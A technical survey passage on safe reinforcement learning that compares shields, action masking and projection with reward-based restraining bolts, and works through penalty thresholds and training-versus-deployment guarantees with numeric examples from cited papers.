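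This placement needs no change to how the agent selects actions, and it also works on a policy that has finished training. The policy needs no input beyond the environment's state. A company could therefore put a shield around a controller that it bought and cannot retrain. The shield still enforces the safety rule, but the policy may perform poorly if the shield's corrections lead to situations that did not occur in its training.

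### What the shield puts in place of an unsafe action

The basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces an unsafe proposed action with an arbitrary safe one, as long as the shield always makes the same substitution in the same situation. This is simple but can skew exploration. If an agent chooses uniformly among ten actions, of which three are safe, the environment executes the fixed substitute 80 percent of the time and each of the other two safe actions 10 percent of the time.

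A shield that draws a random safe action instead gives each of the three an equal share. Krasowski and colleagues point out that this favors exploration over using what the agent already knows. A failsafe controller, such as one that always brakes, needs only one safe action per state, so it suits systems that lack the time to compute the whole safe set. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. It requires a measure of distance between actions, which exists for thrusts but not for a choice between "open" and "close".

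Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield takes the first safe action on the list and chooses its own only if every listed action is unsafe. If the agent ranks all actions by estimated value, the result is the same as choosing the highest-valued action that a preemptive shield allows. A shorter list gives part of that benefit.

Ranking also lets the agent learn more per step. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can update four estimates at once, one for each of those actions and one for the action the shield chose. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or another robot circling the middle. Only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for corrections found the best route, while agents that proposed a single action or were penalized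 settled on a worse one. This is a result from one small grid world, but it fits the concern of Könighofer and colleagues that overwriting actions can slow exploration.

### Who gets the credit after a replacement

When the shield replaces an action, the action executed in the environment differs from the one the agent proposed, so the designer has to decide which action's value estimate to update with the reward.

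Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe action E, the shield executes S instead, and the reward is 1. The learning rate is 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the update ignores future value. Each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, so crediting S with the reward raises its estimate to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. A penalty of −1 for E lowers its estimate to 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5.

| What the agent updates | Estimate for E | Estimate for S |
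|---|---|---|
| S with the reward | 0 | 0.5 |
| S with the reward, E with a fine of −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| S and E, both with the reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E with the reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| E with the reward plus a fine of −1 | 0 | 0 |

**Updating only S** changes the agent's estimate of S but not of E. This works here because S now looks better than E. If the reward had been −1, the value of S would have dropped to −0.5, below E's value of 0. The agent would then propose E on every later visit, the shield would execute S each time, and E's value would never be updated.

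Fining the unsafe action E teaches the agent to propose the safe action S itself, so the shield steps in less often, but only if the fine is large enough. Repeated fines of −1 move the agent's estimate of E's value towards −1, and if every safe action in that state is worth −2, the agent still prefers E. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore warn that fines do not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions.

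Crediting both the agent's proposed action E and the shield's replacement S teaches the agent that E is as good as S. This is true as long as the shield turns E into S, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing E. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training whether the designer penalizes E or credits it.

**Crediting only E** gives it the reward that S produced, so the agent will favor E. Könighofer and colleagues warn that this breaks the link between action and reward, and advise assigning the reward to S, the action the shield chose.

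A common variant adds the fine to the reward, so the size of the fine matters. Here the fine exactly cancels the reward, so the agent learns nothing from the step. A fine of −2 would have moved E to −0.5.

### When learning still converges

Q-learning with a table provably finds the best policy for an ordinary MDP, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this kind of guarantee survives a shield, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP. Krasowski and colleagues write out its transitions for the post-posed case. In the notation used here, with g for the shield's state and ρ for the replacement rule, they are

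P′((s, g), a, s′) = P(s, a, s′) if a is safe in (s, g)

P′((s, g), a, s′) = sum over safe actions b of ρ(b | s, g) · P(s, b, s′) otherwise

The reward changes in the same way. To the agent, an unsafe action has the same effects as its replacement. Any algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore converges on this one, under two conditions.

The learner must see the shield's state. Otherwise the process is no longer Markov, as happens with the bomb rule when the robot cannot see the count.

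The replacement rule must also stay the same throughout training. It may be random and may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the agent's ranking, but its probabilities must not change over time. A human operator who picks the substitutes and gradually changes habits would break this condition. So would a probabilistic shield whose risk threshold loosens as the agent improves, an option that Könighofer and colleagues describe. In that case, convergence can start only once the threshold stops changing.

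A constant penalty meets both conditions, since it only changes the rewards of the MDP. In theory it also doesn't lower the best achievable task return, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the best safe action itself. But the proof doesn't cover how long the agent takes to learn this, and most deep reinforcement learning algorithms have no convergence guarantee for a shield to preserve.

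### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods experimentally in a 2022 study, revised in 2023, that predates newer ways of masking continuous actions.

The experiments used two simulated control tasks, which were keeping a pendulum upright and holding a drone with two controls at a fixed point while random disturbances push it. All three methods relied on the same precomputed set of safe states. Each of five algorithms trained ten times with each method, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. Replacement drew a random safe action, and masking used the rescaling formula where actions were continuous.

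No shielded agent broke the safety rule. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward on the drone task and needed the fewest interventions. The table gives results from 30 test episodes for three of the algorithms. TD3 is a method for continuous actions that learns one action per state instead of probabilities. The agents in the table learned from the action they proposed, without a penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better.

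| Drone task | No shield (violation rate) | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 (0.94) | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 (0.00) | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 (0.95) | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

A different method performs best in each row, so the average does not show which one a given system should use. Some of the differences between methods are also no larger than the variation between episodes. On the pendulum, the three methods performed almost identically for most algorithms.

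Whether the agent learned from the proposed or the executed action sometimes mattered more than the method. With replacement and discrete PPO, agents that learned from the proposed action scored −0.13, and the shield intervened on 2 percent of steps. Agents that learned from the executed action scored −0.42, with interventions on 82 percent of steps. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it assumes that its training data came from its current policy, and an action chosen by the shield violates this assumption. TD3 is off-policy and can learn from actions chosen by other policies. Its scores were almost the same whether it learned from the proposed action (−0.19) or the executed one (−0.18).

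The advice to tie the reward to the executed action is sound for Q-learning and other off-policy algorithms, but Krasowski and colleagues recommend against it for on-policy ones. They prefer to assign the reward to the proposed action and add a penalty. On average, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and a constant penalty was enough.

They would not recommend projection to a designer starting from scratch. Small numerical errors sometimes made its optimization problem unsolvable, so the system needed a fallback. Projection also puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step.

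### Action aliasing

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyzes another weakness of projection, which it calls action aliasing. The shield maps many different proposals to the same safe action, so they all lead to the same next state and reward.

Suppose thrust runs from 0 to 10, values up to 5 are safe, and the best thrust is 3. Let the value of executing thrust u be −(u − 3)². The shield changes proposals of 6, 8 and 10 to 5, so all three are worth −4. The agent gets no sign that 6 is closer to the best action than 10 is.

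The tie between E and S in the credit table is the same effect with discrete actions. It does little harm there, because the agent also tries S and can compare the two estimates directly. Algorithms for continuous actions often learn by following the slope of the value estimate instead. They train a critic network, which estimates the value of each action, and an actor network, which is the policy. The actor shifts its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. When the actor proposes 4, the slope is −2, which pushes the proposal down towards 3. When it proposes 8, the estimate is flat, so the proposal doesn't change.

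With several controls, the slope disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, so the actor can still move along the edge. In an illustration with the drone, Markgraf and colleagues made 50 policy updates in a fixed state. Without a shield, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With projection, the policy stayed outside the safe set, and the corrected action was not the best one.

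The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 0.5, a proposal of 8 receives a reward of −4 − 0.5 × 3² = −8.5 and a proposal of 6 receives −4.5, so the reward again increases towards the safe range.

Markgraf and colleagues also ask where the learning algorithm should account for the projection. The designer can treat the shield as part of the environment, so that the critic scores the proposed action, or treat the projection as the last layer of the policy, so that the critic scores only the executed action. In the second case, training computes how the executed action would change if the proposal changed. At a proposal of 8 it would not change, so the actor is stuck again.

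In theory, placing the shield in the policy or in the environment is equally good, because the best policy earns the same return either way. The two designs also produce identical updates for A2C, a policy-gradient method whose critic scores only states. The slope that TD3 learns from always vanishes when the shield is in the policy, but when the shield is in the environment, it vanishes only if the critic is accurate. A real critic has errors, which may leave enough slope to learn from.

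The experiments with TD3 fit this explanation. The table shows mean test-time returns on four tasks (higher is better). "With a remedy" means the shield-in-policy design plus the better of two additions, each of which discourages proposals far from the safe set. The last two columns use the best of four weights.

| Task | Shield in environment | Shield in policy | In environment, with a fine | In policy, with a remedy |
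|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation around obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without additions, the shield in the environment clearly outperformed the shield in the policy on three of the four tasks. With them, the shield in the policy matched or beat the shield in the environment on all four in the paper's statistical tests. However, the last two columns look better than they should because they use the best of four weights, and the returns varied widely between runs.

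Training is sensitive to the weight of the penalty. On the pendulum, TD3 with the shield in the environment scored −11.5 without a penalty and −45.5 with the largest weight. A2C on the same task improved from −177 without a penalty to −25 with a weight of 0.5, but fell to −156 with a weight of 2. A penalty that is harmless in theory can therefore badly degrade training in practice, and the right weight differs between algorithms.

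The shield-in-policy design is also slower, because each update has to differentiate through the projection. Training took about 3.5 times as long on the navigation task and about 12 times as long on the drone and battery tasks.

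## Restraining the agent through its rewards

A restraining bolt only adds observations and rewards, so a designer can attach it even to an agent whose inner workings are hidden. Whether the agent then follows the rule depends on how large the bolt's rewards and penalties are compared with what the agent can gain by breaking it.

### Assembling a restraining bolt

De Giacomo and colleagues define a bolt as a set of features together with a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where rᵢ is the reward attached to the formula φᵢ.

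1. Choose the facts that the rules mention, such as a guest's age, and the sensors or software that will detect them. The agent does not need to have these sensors.
2. Write each rule as a formula over those facts, in linear temporal logic for finite runs or in an extension of it that includes regular expressions.
3. Translate each formula into its own automaton with standard software. The automaton is in an accepting state whenever the run so far satisfies the formula.
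4. Run the automata alongside the agent. After each step, the bolt updates them from the newly detected facts, passes their states to the agent as extra observations, and adds rᵢ to the reward if automaton i is in an accepting state.

The agent therefore learns from

total reward = task reward + sum of rᵢ over all automata in an accepting state

These steps include no description of how actions change the world. The designer of the water tank's shield had to know the maximum inflow, while a bolt for the same tank needs only a level sensor and a record of the valve's positions. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent learns and makes its early mistakes in a simulator before it works in the real world. The simulator must therefore reproduce everything the bolt detects, including the ages of simulated guests.

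Their party robot must serve each guest one drink and one snack, but no alcohol to minors. It observes its own position and the locations of people, drinks and snacks, and earns a reward for each delivery. Without a bolt, it learns to carry one item to any person by the shortest path. The bolt reads each guest's identity, age and items received. With two guests, 17 automaton states are enough. Sixteen cover the combinations of what each guest has received (nothing, a drink, a snack or both), and one failed state covers a second helping or alcohol for a minor.

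Suppose a 12-year-old sits at the left table and the robot takes wine there. The automaton enters the failed state, and the episode ends without the bonus. In another episode the robot takes juice, and the automaton advances. De Giacomo and colleagues give part of the bonus for such progress, so the robot gets some reward before it completes all four deliveries. Over many episodes, its estimate of the reward for taking wine to the left table falls below its estimate for juice. The robot has no concept of a minor and learns only that wine earns less reward at that table. In the experiment, it found a policy that followed the rule after about a minute of simulation.

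De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning with a bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on the product of the agent's observations and the automaton states. An optimal policy for this product problem is also optimal for the original problem, so any standard algorithm works without modification.

The reduction requires the agent's observations and the automaton states to together contain everything that helps predict the next step, a condition the proof does not discuss. The condition held in the experiment because the guests had fixed places, so a guest's position indicated their age. If guests changed seats between episodes, the robot could not tell who was a minor until it had already served one alcohol. It could still learn to serve juice to everyone, which satisfies this rule, but it could not learn a rule that also required wine for the adults.

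Keeping the two sets of features apart lets a designer reuse a bolt with different agents. De Giacomo and colleagues fitted one bolt to two agents that played Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The bolt's rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The bolt tracked the bricks, while the agents observed only the paddle and the ball. One agent could only move and the other could also shoot at the bricks, and both learned to clear the columns in order.

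### How large the payment must be

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 10 by two routes. The forbidden route takes 4 steps and the permitted one takes 8. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward at step n has the weight 0.9^(n−1), and the routes are worth

forbidden: 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29

permitted: 10 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 4.78

The agent takes the forbidden route unless the restraining bolt closes the gap of 2.51 between the two routes' discounted returns. If the bolt gives a bonus B for compliance at the goal, (10 + B) × 0.9⁷ must exceed 7.29, so B must exceed about 5.24. If it instead applies a penalty P at step 2 of the forbidden route, 7.29 − 0.9 × P must be less than 4.78, so P must exceed about 2.79.

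With a penalty below these thresholds, the restraining bolt does not prevent violations. An agent that has learned the best policy under a penalty of 2.7 takes the forbidden route every time and incurs the penalty.

The thresholds scale with the task reward. If reaching the goal is worth 100, the bonus must exceed 52.4 and the penalty 27.9. De Giacomo and colleagues note that setting the bolt's rewards requires knowing the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards, but they do not address how to choose the scaling factor. A designer who later raises the task reward, perhaps to speed up learning, can make the bonus or penalty too small to enforce the rule without noticing.

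Bonuses and penalties respond very differently to a longer permitted route.

| Length of permitted route | Bonus at the goal must exceed | Penalty at step 2 must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 5.24 | 2.79 |
| 12 steps | 13.2 | 4.61 |
| 20 steps | 44.0 | 6.60 |

The agent receives the bonus at the end of the long route, so discounting shrinks it along with the goal reward, and the bonus must grow exponentially to compensate. The penalty never has to exceed 8.1, because a penalty of that size reduces the forbidden route's value to zero.

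The penalty needed to make the agent comply is larger when the forbidden route only sometimes breaks the rule. If it does so one time in ten, the expected penalty is a tenth of the nominal one, and the threshold rises from 2.79 to 27.9. A higher discount factor lowers the threshold. At 0.99, four extra steps reduce the agent's return so little that a bonus of 0.42 or a penalty of 0.39 is enough.

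### Why paying for compliance can backfire

In this example, the agent receives the bonus once, at the goal. But a bolt that follows the definition literally gives its reward at every step where the automaton is in an accepting state. For a rule of the form "never do X", that means every step until the first violation, including steps where X is impossible. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan reported in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that their agents prolonged their runs to keep collecting this reward and got stuck in cycles.

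In the worked example, a merchant crosses a map to a market. It receives a reward of 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The rule forbids cutting wood, and the restraining bolt adds a reward of r for each step at which the rule holds. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack, and it can fight its way out. The table gives the values of three policies at a discount factor of 0.9. The last column shows the values if the bolt instead subtracts r for each violation.

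| Policy | Value with r paid for compliance | Value with r charged per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sell ore only, as the rule demands | 75.4 + 6.51r | 75.4 |
| Sell ore and wood | 143.0 + 5.86r | 143.0 − 0.66r |
| Stay among the bandits until the damage ends the run | −10.3 + 7.94r | −10.3 |

With a reward of r for compliance, the merchant gives up the wood only if r exceeds 103.1. It leaves the bandits only if r is below 60.0, because a stay among them lasts 15 steps and the trip to market only 10. No value of r meets both conditions. Neufeld and colleagues concede that changing the discount factor might help, but designers have often already tuned it for the task.

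With a penalty per violation, any r above 103.1 works, and staying with the bandits is never worthwhile. The two schemes differ only by r per step of the run. If all runs had the same length, that difference would be constant and the agent would behave the same way under both.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore use formulas that express violations of the rules rather than the rules themselves. For a rule such as "whenever β holds, α must hold", the designer writes the formula for a violation, "at some point β holds and α does not", and attaches a negative reward to it. Reaching an accepting state then means that the agent has broken the rule.

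Once a violation formula becomes true, it stays true, so the automaton would remain in its accepting state for the rest of the run. The agent would then be penalized at every step whatever it did, and further violations would add no extra penalty. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. In one of their tests, the merchant had to cross one dangerous area but could avoid another. It avoided the second area, and they note that it would have entered without the reset.

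De Giacomo and colleagues offer another solution. A designer can include a marker for the end of the episode in the formula, so that the agent receives the bonus only once and loses its reason to linger. The bonus then has to be large enough to still matter after discounting over the whole run, as in the table of route lengths.

If every route to the goal breaks a rule, a large enough penalty makes doing nothing the best policy. In the merchant's world, the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. With a penalty for danger as its only rule, an agent circled near its home until time ran out.

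### Computing the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues chose their 2024 penalties by trial and error. A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced the guesswork with an algorithm. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent has several separate reward signals. Here each rule supplies one signal, which counts its violations, and the task supplies another. For given penalties r₁, r₂ and so on, the value of a policy is

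task return − r₁ × n₁ − r₂ × n₂ − …

where nᵢ is the expected discounted number of violations of rule i. The algorithm has three stages.

1. Convex hull value iteration, a variant of a standard planning method, finds every policy that is the best one for at least some choice of penalties.
2. From this collection, the algorithm picks the policy that complies best with the rules.
3. A linear program finds the penalties with the smallest sum for which that policy beats all the others by a small margin ε.

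In the two-route example, the forbidden route has a task return of 7.29 and a discounted violation count of 0.9, since the violation happens at step 2. The permitted route has a task return of 4.78 and a violation count of 0. The linear program has one condition, 4.78 ≥ 7.29 − 0.9r + ε, and returns a penalty r just above 2.79.

The computed penalties for the merchant are lower than the ones set by hand for much the same rules.

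| Violation | Set by hand, 2024 | Computed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a dangerous area | 5 | 2.9 |
| Not giving up the goods when bandits attack | 120 | 67.7 |
| Cutting wood | 100 | 88.1 |

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that complies best with the rules minimizes the discounted count of violations for every rule at once. Such a policy exists if the rules do not conflict, meaning that every state has at least one action that is optimal for each rule considered alone.

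When rules conflict, the designer ranks them. The target policy has the fewest discounted violations of the top rule, then, among policies that tie on that rule, the fewest violations of the next, and so on. Such a policy always exists, and the computed penalties make it optimal. Task return decides between policies that tie on every rule.

The merchant has such a conflict if it must reach the market before sunset and also stay out of dangerous areas. When the market rule was ranked higher, the algorithm set its penalty at 15.5 and the penalty for danger at 57.5. The agent crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid, arrived in time, and kept out of a second dangerous area even though the route through it offered more resources. Designers should therefore not set penalties by importance alone. The market rule needed the smaller penalty here, presumably because the merchant already has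 a reason to go to the market, where it sells its goods.

Minimizing the discounted count of violations can increase their total number. At a discount factor of 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps from now together count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, so a policy that minimizes the discounted count would choose the two later violations.

Choosing the penalties also takes a lot of computation. The number of candidate policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and computing the penalties for the sunset example, a small grid world, took about 2.5 hours on a server. The method uses value iteration, which requires the environment's transition probabilities, so it needs a model that the bolt itself does not. It also uses tabular learning, and Neufeld and colleagues call extending it to deep learning a major remaining step.

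The size of the punishment makes no difference if the learning algorithm ranks compliance above the task. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used this approach with an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man and must not eat ghosts. The agent estimates violations and the game score separately, and uses the score only to choose among actions with acceptable violation estimates. Neufeld compared this with adding weighted rewards together, and both methods arrived at the same policy.

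Separate estimates also make it easier to change the rules. Setting a rule's penalty to zero suspends it without new training, which partly answers the objection that every rule change requires retraining. In a test by Neufeld and colleagues, a permission to cut wood one time took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at a later one, and then went back to obeying the ban. But the estimates still describe behaviour under the old rules, so the adjusted policy may not be the best under the new rules.

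### Whether a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe

Instead of calculating the penalty, a designer can set a very large one. Several theorems give conditions under which this works, at least for an agent that has found its optimal policy.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest positive result. It considers a deterministic environment where the agent must stay out of a set of failure states. A state is viable if the agent can avoid failure from there forever, which is the same idea as the winning region of a safety game. The paper proves that there is a finite threshold p* such that, for any failure penalty above p*, every optimal policy that starts in a viable state is safe and earns the highest task return that any safe policy can earn.

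The threshold depends on T, the longest time that can pass between the moment when failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. If the task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the worst viable state has a value of 0, their formula becomes

p* = ((1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ) / γ^T

At γ = 0.9, the penalty must exceed 2.1 if failure follows immediately, 23 if it can take 10 steps, and about 2,150 if it can take 50. At γ = 0.99, the threshold for the 50-step delay is only 68. An agent with a lower γ gives less weight to a distant failure, so it takes a larger penalty to change the decision that causes it. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend applying the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. For a car heading for a cliff, that is when it can no longer brake in time. To locate that point, however, a designer needs the same knowledge of the environment that goes into a shield.

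Badly designed task rewards also raise the penalty threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned 1 for resting exactly at its target and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, it could collect rewards on its way to a crash, so the penalty had to be 111.

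Their theorem assumes a deterministic environment, a limit on T, and exact values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values. A safe option must also exist. *The Weakest Link* (2026) makes the same point about its own scheme of ever larger penalties for training language models: if no policy can meet the constraint, every policy incurs the penalty and the argument fails.

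Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow randomness. They study tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, with no discounting. "Safe" here means that the agent has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, which may be well above zero. A penalty is sufficient for any such task if it exceeds

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step. D is the longest expected time to the end of the task under any policy, and C measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. The reasoning resembles the example of the route that breaks the rule one time in ten. The numerator limits how much task reward a less safe policy can gain, and C is the smallest amount of extra risk it can take to gain it. With rewards between −0.1 and 1 and D = 50, the penalty must exceed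 55 if C = 1 and 550 if C = 0.1.

As defined, C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which is true in almost any environment, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. The proof that the penalty is large enough still works if C is redefined as the smallest nonzero difference in safety between policies. C and D are also hard to measure because both depend on all possible policies, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far.

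Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no single choice of rewards and discount factor ensures, for all transition probabilities, that the optimal policy is the one most likely to keep a safety rule forever. A finite threshold still exists for each known environment, but a designer who does not know the probabilities cannot pick one setting that works for all of them.

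Consider an agent choosing between two routes. Route A has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule at the first step and is safe afterwards. Route B has a 0.05 percent chance of breaking it at every step, so over an endless run it is certain to break the rule. At γ = 0.9, the discounted probability of the first violation is 0.01 for A and about 0.005 for B. The penalty multiplies both numbers, so the agent prefers B whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million. At γ = 0.99, B's discounted probability rises to about 0.048, and the agent correctly prefers A. But if B's risk per step is ten times smaller, the agent makes the same mistake even at γ = 0.99.

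Alur and colleagues show that average rewards avoid this. If the agent earns 1 for each step at which the rule still holds and 0 for every step after a violation, its long-run average reward equals the probability that it never breaks the rule. However, they also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for a safety rule after a number of trials calculated in advance from the size of the problem. If a risk like route B's is slow enough, it may not show up in those trials.

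Penalties also cannot express a limited tolerance for risk. Suppose a designer accepts a discounted risk of 1 percent. In a two-state example by Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within this limit takes the risky action with 10 percent probability. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and if it is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the risky action is equally good, so the penalty does not lead the agent to choose 10 percent.

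Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic for continuous control, add a reward for randomness, so their optimal policies give every action some probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty can make such a policy match the strictly safe one. If a safe action is worth 5 more than an unsafe one, and the weight on randomness is 1, the agent still takes the unsafe one about 0.7 percent of the time. A large enough penalty makes this as rare as the designer wants. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is also the one the strictly safe policy favors, so a system that always executes that action can be safe. This result again assumes a deterministic environment.

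In practice, a very large penalty slows learning. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for falling into lava in a small grid world, large penalties lengthened training and small ones produced policies that ended in the lava. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, adds that large penalty coefficients make deep learning updates noisier and can produce overly cautious behaviour. Massiani and colleagues expect the best choice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough, although their formula usually depends on quantities the designer does not know.

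## What each method guarantees in training and in deployment

The theorems about penalties apply to an agent that has already found its optimal policy. Anyone approving a system also needs to know what can happen during training, and what still holds in deployment if the policy is not optimal. The guarantees differ by method and by phase.

| Case | Guarantee | Conditions | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
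| Shield in training | No violation from the first step | Abstraction, labels and execution of actions are correct; every episode starts in the winning region | The environment does something the abstraction rules out |
| Rewards in training | None | Violations usually become rarer if the penalty is large enough and exploration fades | Violations level off above zero |
| Shield in deployment | No violation while the shield runs | As in training, and the shield responds before each action | As in training |
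| Rewards in deployment | None from training alone | Model checking can add a guarantee if the model is accurate | A single violation |

### Training behind a shield

With a correct abstraction, a shield prevents every violation from the first step of training, when the agent's choices are still random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compares training with and without a shield in six grid worlds where the agent perceives only part of its surroundings. Averaged over the six worlds, a policy-gradient agent broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 episodes without a shield and in none with one.

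In training, each episode begins with a reset, and the shield can guarantee safety only if the reset puts the agent in the winning region. In the hot-water tank, 588 combinations of valve state and water level obey the rule at the start, but nine are outside the winning region. If a simulator draws starting states evenly from all 588, about 15 of every 1,000 episodes begin where the shield cannot rule out a violation.

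In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) solve this problem for a drone by drawing random starting states until the safety filter can find a safe way to continue from one. A safety filter is the control engineer's counterpart of a post-posed shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation can occur only if the environment has contradicted the abstraction, so these contradictions can give early warning. Suppose the designer assumed that the tank's inflow is at most 2 liters per second, but it can reach 2.5. If the level rises from 50.7 to 53.2 liters in one second, it moves up three bands, which the abstraction rules out. A designer who logs such steps learns of the mistake while the tank is still half empty.

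A clean log does not prove that the abstraction is correct. Under the same faulty assumption, a rise from 50.2 to 52.7 liters moves the level up only two bands, which the abstraction allows. The alarm also depends on correct labels. If the level sensor sticks at 50 liters, its readings fit the abstraction while the tank overflows, and only a separate device, such as an overflow switch, would reveal the violation.

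A shield that allows some risk does not guarantee that the agent will never violate the safety requirement, even when the shield's model is correct. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a slippery floor beside lava, with shields that allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001. A small number of violations still occurred with both shields.

### Training with rewards

A reward-trained agent normally learns what a penalty costs by incurring it. The exploration rate alone makes violations very likely. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents with 20 percent random moves. Suppose the agent has four actions and the rule forbids one of them. A random move picks the forbidden action one time in four, so the chance per step is

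0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

and the chance of at least one violation in 100 such steps is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The expected number of violations is five. The size of the penalty does not affect this number, because random moves do not depend on the agent's estimates. Even an agent that has learned perfectly that the action is harmful still takes it at this rate for as long as it explores in this way. With 1 percent random moves, the chance of at least one violation falls to 22 percent over 100 steps, but it is 92 percent over 1,000. The true figures are higher early in training, because the agent may also choose the forbidden action deliberately before its estimates reflect the penalty.

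Designers therefore usually train such agents in a simulator, where a violation costs only computing time.

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated the difference between the two methods in 2025 with two simulated drones on a grid. The agent controlled one drone and had to deliver a package without hitting a building or the other drone. It received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation, and a small penalty for each step. Könighofer's team computed the shield by modeling the second drone as an adversary that tries to collide, so the shield's guarantee holds however that drone behaves.

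The agent trained for about 120,000 steps with a preemptive shield and without one, and the results were averaged over five runs. The shielded agent committed no violations, while the unshielded agent's violations accumulated during training. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward, but it learned from the penalty only through collisions that would have destroyed real drones.

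In other experiments the violations did not stop. On the slippery floor, Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Alshiekh and colleagues' unshielded self-driving car earned increasing reward but was still crashing into walls when the simulation ended. Reward can rise while the violation rate stays constant, so a designer should count violations separately. If the count keeps climbing steadily after the reward has leveled off, the agent has probably stopped learning about the rule.

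### A reward-trained policy in service

De Giacomo and colleagues state that they guarantee neither compliance during training nor "the hard satisfaction of constraints even after training". They expect that, given enough training, the policy will generally satisfy the rule in the real world, but they have no theorem showing this. The trained policy may break the rule because the best policy breaks it or because training did not find the best policy.

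The best policy breaks the rule if no policy can keep it. This can happen because De Giacomo and colleagues place no limits on the rules a restraining bolt may specify. In their party example, a robot must serve every guest a drink and keep alcohol from minors, which is impossible if wine is the only drink left and the last guest is 12 years old. The best policy also breaks the rule if the penalty is below the threshold calculated in the previous section.

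Even a large penalty may not prevent unsafe actions when the agent is unsure of its situation. In one of the grid worlds of Carr and colleagues, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. It receives a reward of −1,000 for hitting a trap and +1,000 for reaching the exit. At one point the unshielded agent estimated the value of moving south at 784 and of moving west at 733. Moving south was dangerous from one of its possible positions and advantageous from others. It moved south twice and hit a trap. An agent that maximizes its average reward takes such a risk whenever the odds are good enough, whereas a shield forbids the move if it is unsafe from even one possible position.

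The second problem is that the learned policy may not be optimal. De Giacomo and colleagues chose a time limit for each experiment so that training always found a policy that followed the rule, but they note that these policies were generally not optimal. Their algorithm, a relative of Q-learning called Sarsa, also estimates the value of an action assuming that the random moves will continue. It therefore favors routes where a random move does less harm, which may not be the best routes once the random moves stop.

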